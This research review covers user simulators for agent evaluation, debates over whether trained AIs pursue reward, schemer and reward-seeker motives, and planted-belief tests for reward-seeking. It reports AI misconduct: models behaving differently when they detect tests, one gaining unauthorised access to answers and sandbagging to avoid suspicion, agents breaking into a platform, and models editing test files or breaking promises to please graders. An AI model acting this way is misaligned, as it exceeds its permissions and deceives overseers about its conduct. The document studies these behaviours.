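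Zhu and colleagues did not compare these success rates with people's. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) did, using 483 human conversations from the study by Zhou and colleagues. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer without a profile, the AI's success rate was 21 points away from its rate with people. With profiles from *RealUserSim*, the gap was more than 30 points. The share of failures caused by the user was off by 12 points without a profile and by more than 60 with one. The profiles did less harm with GPT-5.4 Mini and sometimes brought the success rate closer to people's. Kantharuban and Mueller were promoting a rival method, which did better than the profiles in most of their comparisons, but their results also show that a plain simulator can produce results closer to those with people than a more human-sounding one does.

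One likely reason is that a profile copies a person's style from one situation into another where their incentives are different. Someone who types carelessly when asking a chatbot for recipe ideas may write much more carefully when an airline owes them $400.

A better check is whether a simulator reacts as people do when the AI changes. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a collection of more than 4,000 conversations about shopping for clothes. Without telling participants, the researchers randomly gave them either a helpful AI or one that misread their requests and searched badly. Participants later reported how satisfied or frustrated they had been at each turn of the conversation.

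The researchers then built simulators using only the conversations with the helpful AI, and tested them with the bad one. A simulator that worked from general instructions stayed unnaturally patient and polite. Two others, one that looked up similar human conversations and one that had trained on human conversations, became more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, as people had. These two had apparently learned something about how people respond to bad service, beyond just copying how people talk to a good assistant.

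This is a stronger test than measuring style, because developers use simulators to test AIs that nobody has talked to yet. But it covered only one kind of bad AI, and the participants were paid contractors who knew the prototype might work poorly. A classifier could still identify nearly all the simulated conversations, and Meshi and Goldman say nobody yet knows how realistic a simulator has to be to train a good AI.

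### Ranking AIs and predicting their scores

A developer may only need to know which of two AIs is better. For this purpose, *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (2024) requires that whenever one AI scores higher than another with simulated users, it also scores higher with real ones. A simulator can meet this condition even if all its scores are wrong. If two AIs succeed with 60% and 55% of real people but 75% and 70% of simulated users, both simulated scores are 15 points too high, but they still rank the AIs correctly.

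Testing with simulated customers leads to the wrong choice of AI if it doesn't reveal a weakness that only one of the two has. Suppose the second AI rarely asks for missing information. Simulated customers volunteer everything, so this AI might succeed with 78% of them and appear better.

In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) provide evidence that a language model can rank search systems well even when it scores them badly. They compared a language model's ranking of 12 search systems with a ranking based on human assessors' judgments. On three collections of conversations, the two rankings agreed on about 83%, 95% and 95% of pairs of systems. On the first collection, agreement fell to about two thirds for the six systems closest in quality, which is not reliably better than chance.

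They also compared searches using simulated users' messages with searches using messages written by people. On one difficult collection, the human messages scored only 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1 for finding relevant passages near the top of the results, while messages from an ordinary prompted simulator scored about 0.15. The human messages found nothing relevant on 86% of turns, but the simulator's messages found something relevant on 57% of those turns. A company that tested its search with this simulator would wrongly conclude that the search worked for real people. Messages from a model trained on the human messages scored about 0.03, close to the human score.

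The good rankings came from the model's judgments of whether search results were relevant, and they were just as good without any simulated personality. These results therefore don't show that simulated conversations rank systems well.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested simulators on whole conversations. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine AIs on a maths problem or a document. Ratings based on simulated conversations had a rank correlation with people's ratings of 0.77 for maths and 0.70 for documents when the simulator used a detailed profile of the person, and 0.61 and 0.55 when it did not. The comparison grouped conversations by AI and by difficulty or type of document, so some of this correlation could arise just because hard problems get lower ratings in both real and simulated conversations. The profiles also came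 from the conversations that the researchers were trying to reproduce, which a developer with a new AI would not have.

Simulators can agree closely on a ranking that differs from people's. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how AIs handle people's emotions, rankings from two simulators made by different companies had a correlation of 0.93. Their correlations with a human ranking were 0.82 and 0.70, and both placed the top two AIs from the human ranking in the middle. A simulator that behaves realistically also doesn't necessarily rank systems well. In *SimEval-IR* (2026), how well simulated search sessions fooled a classifier had almost no correlation with how well the simulator ranked search systems across two pooled datasets, though the correlation was moderate in one of them.

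There is still no evidence on whether simulators rank customer-service agents in the same order as tests with people do. Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues each had people talk to only one AI, and Kantharuban and Mueller say they did not test rankings either. Developers can reasonably use simulators to discard versions that do much worse than the others. But they need to test at least some versions with people to choose between similar ones or to say how often an AI will succeed with customers. If the gap between simulated and human results is about the same for each version tested with people, developers can be more confident in the simulated results for similar versions.

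### When the AI recognises a simulated person

The effects discussed so far arise because simulated customers act differently from real ones. The AI itself could also act differently if it can tell that the customer is simulated.

Simulated users often give clues that they aren't human. When Zerhoudi and colleagues showed two leading language models messages from a person and from an ordinary simulator, one model picked out the human 59% of the time and the other 89%. When the simulator had been trained on human messages, they did no better than chance. These figures don't show how often an AI would recognise a simulated customer unprompted, because comparing two messages on request is easier than noticing something odd during a conversation. But in 2026, system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, described models that showed signs of detecting when they were being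 tested.

Suppose an AI misleads 5% of real customers about their right to a refund, but only 1% of customers it recognises as simulated. If it recognises 80% of the simulated customers in a test and treats the rest as real, the measured rate will be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%.

This matters most for behaviour that an AI has a reason to hide or tone down during a test. An AI that pressures customers into giving up a refund could stop when it suspects that someone is checking, whereas one that can't work out how to split a payment between two cards will probably fail with simulated and real users alike.

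Developers can check whether an AI behaves differently when it recognises a simulated user by testing it with simulators that are easier and harder to recognise. If it behaves worse with the more convincing ones, recognition may be the reason, but those simulators may also be more difficult customers. Developers could separate these explanations by keeping the customer's messages the same and changing only other clues that the customer is simulated, such as an obviously invented company name.

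Even with a real person typing, an AI could recognise a test from a detail such as a familiar order number. The tau-bench tasks are public, and Seshadri and colleagues chose an older model for their AI because newer ones might have seen the tasks in training.

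## Does a trained AI want what its training rewarded?

An AI has a reason to behave differently in a test only if that helps it get something it wants. Developers can't observe what an AI wants, so they may assume for convenience that it wants its training reward.

Suppose developers train a cleaning robot by pressing a button that gives it a reward of 1 whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. If the robot wanted reward and was clever enough, it would seize the button and press it all day. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued, under the slogan "reward is not the optimization target", that even if training maximises reward, it doesn't follow that the robot wants reward.

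### What reward does to a network

Turner's argument is mainly about policy gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. After each action, a basic version of these methods adjusts the numbers in the network:

change = step size × reward × slope of ln(probability of the action taken)

Suppose the robot picks up rubbish with probability logistic(z), where z starts at 0, giving a probability of 50%. If it picks some up and earns a reward of 1, the slope of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a step size of 1, z rises to 0.5 and the probability rises to 62%. If the robot ignores the rubbish and earns nothing, z stays the same. The reward scales the adjustment, but the robot does not have to receive it as an input.

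Turner next assumes that the adjustment strengthens whatever computation led to the action. If the robot grabbed a can because its camera detected rubbish straight ahead, training strengthens the link between detecting rubbish and grabbing it. A computation like "pick this up because it will be rewarded" becomes stronger only if it already existed and contributed to the action.

A network can earn a lot of reward without valuing it, so training a network on a reward does not guarantee that it wants that reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) mentions a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin and it learned to run to the right instead.

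Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over doing the task when it can have only one. A reward-optimising cleaning robot would press its reward button and leave the floor dirty rather than clean the floor with the button disconnected. Ordinary training never offers this choice, so the robot's behaviour in training is consistent with wanting either reward or a clean floor, much as a person's choices can be consistent with several reward functions.

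### Selection for reward and for what goes with it

Turner argues that although training selects for policies that earn high reward, it need not produce agents that aim for reward, because it selects just as strongly for aiming at anything that always accompanies reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, a robot that takes rubbish to red objects earns as much reward as one that wants reward. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet many people use contraception.

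*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a small simulation that training can change a trait it does not reward. The researchers gave each action a hidden quality, which determined its reward, and a separate trait, which did not. Training made the trait more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when the correlation was negative. If no available action displayed the trait, training could not change it. The results closely matched the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates changes in a trait to its covariance with success.

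The last result bears on another of Turner's points, that some theorems guarantee reinforcement learning will find the policy with the most reward only if the agent keeps trying every action. If the robot never presses the button, training never strengthens button-pressing. Turner adds that a robot that understood its own training might deliberately avoid the button, as people avoid addictive drugs, because pressing it would train the robot to press it again and leave the floor dirty.

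That extra step is weaker, because it assumes that the robot learned to care about rubbish before it understood reward. Turner has since accepted that language models may not develop in this order. They are trained on text about reward and about AIs that pursue it before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen computations about reward from the start. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that versions of several leading models saved during training reasoned explicitly about what the grader (whatever scores their behaviour) would reward.

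Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning alone won't produce it. An AI that mentions reward may be using the word loosely to mean doing well, or may want reward only as a means to something else. An AI that cheats by writing a test's expected answers into its code may want reward, or may just want the test to pass.

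### Networks that learn to look for reward

In the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the essayist Gwern replies that a simple training algorithm can produce a network that does optimise reward. Gwern's example is a choice between two levers, one of which gives reward more often.

A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever because that lever gives more reward. If someone then swaps the levers' rewards, the network keeps pulling the left one, and further training only slowly undoes the habit. A network with a memory learns to adapt if it can see its past rewards and someone occasionally swaps the levers' rewards during training. When the rewards are swapped after training, it pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches, even though nobody is adjusting its parameters.

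Suppose the better lever gives a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, and there is a 1% chance that someone has just swapped them. A miss on the lever that was better is three times as likely if they were swapped, so each miss triples the odds of a swap, which start at 1 to 99. The odds are 81 to 99 after four misses in a row and 243 to 99 after five, so a network that wants the better lever should switch after the fifth. It can learn to behave as though it were doing this calculation, although the training algorithm contains no model of the levers.

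This refutes any claim that policy gradient training can never produce an agent that pursues reward. It does not show that the network would pass Turner's test, because getting reward is the whole task here and the two options never differ. The network also needs to observe its rewards, or something that reveals them.

The same discussion's examples of programs that search for reward directly include best-of-n sampling, which returns the answer a reward model scores highest, and AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system. AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves and favours those it expects to lead to a win, which its reward function scores as +1. One participant expects smarter agents to resemble these programs, because an agent that plans ahead and predicts its rewards accurately can choose the plan with the most reward. That is true if the agent ranks plans by predicted reward,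 but it could also predict reward accurately and rank plans by how clean they leave the floor.

### Reward as a measure of success

Another reply to Turner distinguishes two meanings of "goal". One is a target state, which an agent tries to bring about, such as a clean floor. The other is a success metric, a quantity the agent uses to learn which states are worth pursuing. On this view, reward is usually a success metric and rarely a target state.

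The distinction matters most for agents that keep learning. Suppose the developers start rewarding the robot for sorting recycling instead of collecting rubbish. If they have frozen its network, it will keep collecting rubbish, but if it is still learning, it will gradually switch, as someone who treats reward as its goal would correctly predict. A learning robot must also decide when to leave a room it knows is full of rubbish and explore another. Those who treat reward as the robot's goal argue that we can't explain such decisions without a common measure of value that the robot tries to increase.

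This is compatible with Turner's main point. The robot might switch to recycling over several months and still, on any given day, choose sorting over pressing the button.

Reward can also predict what a frozen agent does in conditions like those it trained in. In *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on multi-step tasks and compared the trained policies with four known decision rules. Transformers rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like the best possible planner for that outcome, while those rewarded for immediate progress behaved most like a rule that looks one step ahead. When the researchers added intermediate bonuses that did not change which policies were best (the potential shaping described earlier), the transformers still behaved like the planner.

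An analyst who knew only the reward could therefore have predicted roughly how each transformer would act, but not what it would do if the reward no longer matched the outcome.

### Which motives does training favour?

Real training sometimes rewards behaviour that fails the intended task. Suppose an AI learning to write code earns 1 point whenever its program passes the tests. In 5% of tasks, the tests contain a mistake, so only an incorrect program passes. An AI that always writes correct code earns an average of 0.95 points per task, while an AI that writes whatever passes earns 1, so training favours the second.

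Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, turn this observation into a general method. They describe an AI's behaviour as the result of many computations, which they call cognitive patterns. For example, one pattern might add a closing bracket after an opening one, and another might favour any action that it predicts will earn reward. A pattern has more influence the more the AI's actions would change without it.

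The method asks how much each pattern's behaviour would increase the pattern's own influence. For a coding AI, a simple causal graph looks like this:

actions → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence after release → long-term effects

The arrow from reward to influence stands for the training update, which strengthens the patterns behind rewarded actions. An analyst places a possible motive on the graph and works out whether pursuing it would lead to influence after release. Three groups of motives lead to as much of this influence as possible.

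A fitness-seeker wants influence after release for its own sake, or wants a close cause of that influence. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker, which chooses actions according to what it believes the grader rewards. A schemer wants something that influence can bring, such as long-term power, and earns reward in training so that it will still have influence later. The third possibility is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests when there are tests and pleasing the reward model when there is one. If these motives are weighted the right way, the mixture can earn just as much reward as the other two.

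All three groups can behave identically in training and still differ afterwards:

| What the coding AI wants | Faulty test in training | Offer of reward for a harmful act that would stop its release | Safe chance to seize power after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do what its developers intend | Writes correct code and fails | Refuses | Refuses |
| Reward | Passes | Accepts | Depends on whether it expects reward |
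| Influence after release | Passes | Refuses | Depends on how this affects its influence |
| A long-term goal (schemer) | Passes | Refuses | Probably accepts |
| A mixture of narrower things | Passes | Depends on the mixture | Depends on the mixture |

The table describes pure cases, and real motives would probably be mixed. It also shows why refusing a harmful offer is weak evidence of good intentions, since a schemer would refuse too.

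Training strengthens some motives only while the AI's options are limited. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the log file where developers record its reward. If it can't edit the file, it has to pass the tests to get a high number, and training strengthens the motive. If it can edit the file without changing the reward that training uses, it may do that instead of passing the tests, in which case training won't strengthen the motive.

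Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seekers can differ in which reward they want. One might want to maximize reward over a whole episode, the stretch of actions that share a reward. Another might want to maximize only the return on its current action, the discounted sum of the rewards from that step onwards.

If training gives a single undiscounted reward at the end, every action has the same return, so nobody could tell the two kinds of AI apart. But the difference could matter for safety, because an AI that cares only about its current action would find it much harder to carry out a long plan to seize power. Redwood Research suggests that developers could encourage this kind of AI with MONA, the short-sighted training method mentioned earlier.

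### Where the AI starts from

Several motives fit the same training equally well, so Mallen and Shlegeris say that predictions must also account for what they call implicit priors. These are all the other reasons one motive might be more likely than another, including what the AI learned before reinforcement learning began.

A simplified calculation shows how much the starting point can matter. Suppose "write whatever passes" controls the coding AI's decision with probability P, and "write correct code" controls it the rest of the time. The first earns 0.05 points more per task. If P = logistic(z) and the step size is 1, each update raises z by an average of

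0.05 × P × (1 − P)

P takes about 2,200 updates to reach 50% if it starts at 1%, and about 20,000 if it starts at 0.1%. If it starts at zero, it never changes. If developers stopped after 10,000 updates, the AI that started at 1% would usually write whatever passes, while the one that started at 0.1% would almost always write correct code, even though both were trained with the same reward.

This fits Mallen and Shlegeris's report that many current language models probably finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward, because the models never tried them.

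There are prior reasons to expect either a single general motive or many narrow ones. A general motive may be simpler for a network to represent. It also helps with unfamiliar tasks, where an AI that already knows what the grader rewards can earn reward without a specially learned habit. But habits are quick to use, and if developers have only a few kinds of reward function, one narrow motive for each could be enough.

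Arguments about schemers also conflict. Some people conclude that schemers are more likely than reward-seekers because many long-term goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while only a few goals count as seeking reward. But a million possible long-term goals outweigh one reward-seeking goal only if they are, on average, more than a millionth as likely as it is, and counting the goals doesn't show that they are. *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect reward-seekers instead. A schemer has to keep checking whether reward still serves its long-term goal. If the answer in training is always yes, the check is never useful there, and it may fade until the AI wants reward for its own sake.

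Developers also select among AIs after training. They test a model, and if they dislike what they find, they change the training and try again. This should remove reward-seekers that accept harmful offers and models whose mixed motives lead to visible cheating. It could also favour schemers, because a schemer has a reason to pass the tests.

### What the selection model leaves out

The model assumes that an analyst can predict an AI's motives from the behaviour that training rewards, without following every step of training. That may be wrong. Suppose the coding AI tries a crude way of cheating early on, gets caught and is penalised several times. It may then never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. In that case, its motives would depend on the order of events in training as well as on what was rewarded.

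In May 2026, Mallen clarified that the model also leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of an AI's motives. An AI with conflicting motives could notice the conflict and decide which of them it endorses. If training never rewarded or penalised such deliberation, the reward function is little help in predicting the outcome. Mallen also expects AIs to influence one another's motives as their memory and communication improve, much as culture shapes what people want.

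This seems a serious limitation for predictions about future AIs that think for weeks about their own aims, but it matters less for a model that writes code for an hour and then stops. For such a model, developers can use the causal graph mainly to find motives they would otherwise overlook, since they can't use it to assign those motives reliable probabilities.

### Does a predictor want to predict?

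People often make the same inference about systems trained to predict. A language model first learns by minimising logarithmic loss on existing text, so someone might conclude that it wants to predict accurately. If it did, it would have a reason to make the world more predictable, for example by steering users towards questions with obvious answers.

Training on a fixed collection of text can't directly reward such steering, because the model's predictions don't change which word comes next. The loss strengthens computations that assign a high probability to that word. As with reward, those computations need not represent the loss or include a preference about it. In one thought experiment, alien scientists train a captive human to predict alien text by operating on the person's brain after every mistake. The captive might become very good at predicting the text, perhaps by peeking at the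 answers, and still care only about escaping.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a different way to predict what a chatbot will do. They suggest that language models learn from their training text to simulate many kinds of characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, people who talk to a chatbot are talking to something like a character in a story.

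On this account, an analyst should ask what the Assistant would want in a situation, rather than what would reduce the prediction loss. The two can differ, just as a novelist can accurately write the next line of a character who hates accuracy. The proposal also gives one source for the priors in the selection model, since the characters in the text affect which motives later training has to work with. Marks and colleagues cite evidence from models' behaviour and internal workings, but their account doesn't by itself rule out an AI that also learns to want reward.

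### When predictions change what happens next

A predictor's outputs can change the behavior it predicts once people act on them. The program that predicts whether Mr Jones will water his lawn is an example. He waters on 90% of dry mornings, so the program's average loss is lowest, at 0.325, when it predicts 90%. Now suppose the forecast appears on his phone. If it shows 99% for a few weeks, he gets into the habit of watering every dry morning.

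Predicting 99% while he still waters only 90% of the time raises the average loss to 0.47. Once the habit forms, the loss falls to 0.01, so the program can do better in the long run by exaggerating now. But if training uses only each morning's loss, every update pushes the forecast back towards 90%.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this kind of incentive in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. They call an incentive present if acting on it would improve performance. It is hidden if the system would not learn to act on it more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Otherwise it is revealed, though a system may still fail to pursue it because the task is too hard. The causal diagrams described earlier can establish only that an incentive is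 present.

In their simplest test, the system predicts two random numbers each round, both with an average of zero. The best prediction for the current round is zero for both. However, if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for one number gives about 1.25, because the error on that number rises by 0.25 and the error on the other disappears.

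Ordinary training almost never found this trick. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the step size. The loss stayed the same, but with large populations the systems often learned to predict more than 0.5. A copy that happened to do this had easier numbers to predict in the next round, so it scored well and the procedure copied it.

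In a second test, an agent played repeatedly against its own previous move. These were the rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so that only the current reward should matter and the agent should always defect. Agents did so under ordinary policy gradient training but often cooperated under population-based training, even when the procedure compared them after every round. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have a higher score.

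Q-learning, another standard algorithm, revealed the incentive without a population. It estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and it too had a discount factor of zero. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, because the algorithm credited current cooperation with rewards that came from earlier cooperation. An analyst who looked only at the reward function and the discount factor would have mispredicted how these agents behaved.

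Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose system predicted what users would click. By design, users became more interested in topics they saw and returned more often if they liked the top article. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. When systems of equal accuracy were compared, it caused extra drift in users' interests only above 60% accuracy. A change in training can therefore make such drift worse, but the simulation doesn't measure how much drift a real news site would cause.

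The systems in these experiments were very simple. The basic predictor in the first test was just two adjustable numbers, so it makes little sense to say that it wanted anything. Yet it came to act as though it cared about future rounds, because the wider training process rewarded copies that acted this way.

As a remedy, the researchers moved each system to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another system benefited from any change it caused. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to normal levels in most versions of the two small tests, but it did not work well on the simulated news site.

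Developers can create the same kind of selection without population-based training. Suppose a company gives different versions of the watering program to different households and keeps the ones with the lowest loss after a year. The company may keep versions that exaggerate, even though it trained every version on one morning at a time. To know which incentives can shape a system, developers need to examine every stage at which they compare versions and keep the best, including the choice of which to release.

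## How can researchers test what a trained AI is pursuing?

Suppose a coding AI passes every test its developers give it. It may be trying to write the programs they asked for, or it may be trying to get the grader's approval. If the grader approves only of correct programs, both goals lead to the same code, and researchers can't tell them apart by running more tests of the same kind. The driver's record was ambiguous in the same way before the city added a toll.

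An older experiment with the video game CoinRun shows what a better test looks like. The agent runs through a level and earns a reward for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent would have earned the same reward whether it was pursuing the coin or just running right. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this agent to a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

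A useful test has to separate goals that went together in training. Researchers can test whether an AI is pursuing a coin by moving the coin, but to test whether it is pursuing a grader's approval, they have to change what it believes the grader rewards.

### Why prompts and written reasoning are not enough

The easiest way to change that belief would be to state the new one in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe the statement, or may recognise it as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the same study, describes one model that decided to follow the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that. Its answer looked loyal to users, but it was seeking reward, which was the motive the researchers were trying to detect. Another model treated the stated grader preference as a trap and sided with the developer.

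Researchers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which sometimes reveals what it is pursuing. Someone asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4. In another case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

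But a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So at least 7% of transcripts contain an action aimed at the grader but no reasoning about the grader.

Developers have looked for the missing reasoning inside the network. Anthropic reported signs of unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, which changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. The second result is stronger evidence, because a model could notice a grader without acting on it. But it doesn't establish whether the model would satisfy the grader or the developer if the grader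 rewarded something the developer didn't want.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI set up that conflict by training beliefs into a model. They started with choices that have no right answer. In the programming language Python, for example, someone can build a list with a single expression, called a comprehension, or with a loop that adds one item at a time.

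They then wrote a description of a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership wants loops. A language model turned each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers trained one copy of the model to predict the text of these documents. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader wanted loops and the leadership wanted comprehensions. Finally, they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions:

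grader gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions and the leadership wants loops − rate when the grader wants loops and the leadership wants comprehensions

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap. A model that used comprehensions 90% of the time whatever it believed would have a gap of zero, so an existing habit does not count as reward-seeking.

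The documents described only what the authorities wanted, never how AI models behaved. If they had described model behaviour, a model might have copied it, and the gap would then have measured imitation.

The researchers first tried a simpler version in which the documents described only one authority's preference. It failed because a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may conclude that users like them too, and write them to please users. Models trained to please a particular authority changed their behaviour by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and started using them. The model can't make that inference if the documents also say that the leadership wants loops.

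The gap measures how much more the grader influences the model than the other authority does. A gap of zero could mean that neither influences the model, that both influence it equally, or that the model did not recall the documents while programming. The researchers therefore compared the grader with three authorities (users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law) and compared those three with one another.

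### Checking the method on models with known aims

To test whether the gap measures what it should, the researchers trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points against users.

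On three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* attributes this to the training, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its role least well. This explanation is plausible, since the training did move the model towards users. But it means that comparing two versions of a model is more reliable than relying on the size of a single gap.

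Redwood Research provided a more independent check. It had trained two models on programming tasks, and both had learned to edit the files that tested their work. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developers did not intend. Averaged over the three other authorities, the grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 points for the version that cheated. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood Research already had the impression that the training had affected Kimi K2.5 less strongly.

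The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the cheating models seem to have learned something broader than one trick. Reward hacking and reward-seeking are still different things. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination:

| | Behaves as intended | Earns reward in an unintended way |
|---|---|---|
| Does not reason about reward | Solves a programming task as asked | Spins a boat in circles to collect points in a game |
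| Reasons about reward | Leaves the tests alone because a grader might notice cheating | Writes the tests' expected answers into the program |

The bottom left case is the hardest to detect, because nothing is wrong with the behaviour until the model decides that nobody is checking.

The distinction also affects what developers should expect next. A model with a narrow habit of cheating will probably repeat the tricks that worked in training, while a reward-seeker may invent new ones. Meinke, who supervised the study, gives the example of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026. Training had surely never rewarded them for that. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that they seemed to have done it mainly to learn how the test was scored.

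### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points during reinforcement learning that aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version to cover three choices of coding style, six pairs of authorities and both directions of each conflict. They tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

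The average gap rose during the run in all three comparisons that involved the grader. It changed much less in the other three, such as the one between users and EU law. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less consistent on longer programming exercises and on tasks that included a moral dilemma, and the researchers don't know why.

The other three comparisons show that the model did not just become more likely to favour one authority over another in general. But they can't rule out that the rise came only from later versions recalling the documents better. Better recall would widen the gap for a model that had always favoured the grader, while leaving the gap between users and EU law at zero if the model gave them equal weight. The researchers examined recall and longer reasoning separately and concluded that neither explained the rise.

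They also tested a choice that matters more than coding style. A supervisor asks the model to promise that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but the model needs the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, while the other had learned the reverse. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
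|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second for the early version, and about 68 times as high for the late version. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, made the promise and used the tool anyway. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

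The late version already broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the 87% does not show that they made it dishonest. The documents had a large effect only when they presented the grader as rewarding honesty, and then the model mostly kept its promise. This suggests that developers could make such a model honest by convincing it that a grader rewards honesty, but could not rely on its honesty once it believed otherwise.

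These versions had no safety training, so the figures do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. The study also covers only one training run, and most of its tasks were short. An AI that spends weeks on research might respond to graders more or less strongly than one that writes a few lines of Python.

### Approval as a goal or as a means

A large grader gap doesn't show why a model wants approval. A model that wants approval for its own sake and a schemer that wants it only as a means to something else would both have a large gap, because both follow the grader while it has power over them. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both kinds of model.

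Researchers could try to tell the two apart by teaching one copy that developers use the grader's scores to change the model, and the other that developers throw the scores away. A model that wants approval for its own sake should follow the grader in both cases, whereas a schemer has much less reason to care about a score that changes nothing. The test would fail if the schemer suspected that developers were using the scores anyway.

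The second kind of motive requires a model to think about the effects of its own training, and there is now some evidence that models do. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape later behaviour (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*).

Turner suggested that a robot might avoid its reward button so that training would not teach it to press the button again. GLM-5.3's reasoning makes that idea less speculative, though a model that sometimes considers how training will affect it may still be far from reliably steering its own training.

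It also makes the grader gap harder to interpret. Suppose a model believes that the grader rewards broken promises, and keeps its promise so that training will not make it dishonest. Its gap would be small, like that of a model that ignores graders, even though it had considered how training on the grade would change it. This result would be welcome because the model is protecting its honesty. If it were protecting a goal that its developers wanted to remove, a small gap would be falsely reassuring.

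### Artificial beliefs and a failed replication

The method works only if the model treats the planted beliefs as true. These beliefs are often implausible, for example that a company's leadership cares deeply about quotation marks. The researchers found no clear sign that any model doubted the beliefs, but models sometimes failed to recall them during complicated tasks. A more capable model might notice that its beliefs had been tampered with and hide its real preferences.

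Training on the documents also produces a new model, but the conclusions are about the original one. The researchers assume that only the targeted beliefs changed. Their checks on models with known aims support this assumption, but they did not compare the original and new models on a wide range of unrelated prompts.

A small gap is especially hard to interpret because the researchers had to revise the documents and the training procedure many times before the method worked reliably. This matters for *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), a course project that applied the method to Olmo 3 and did not replicate the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

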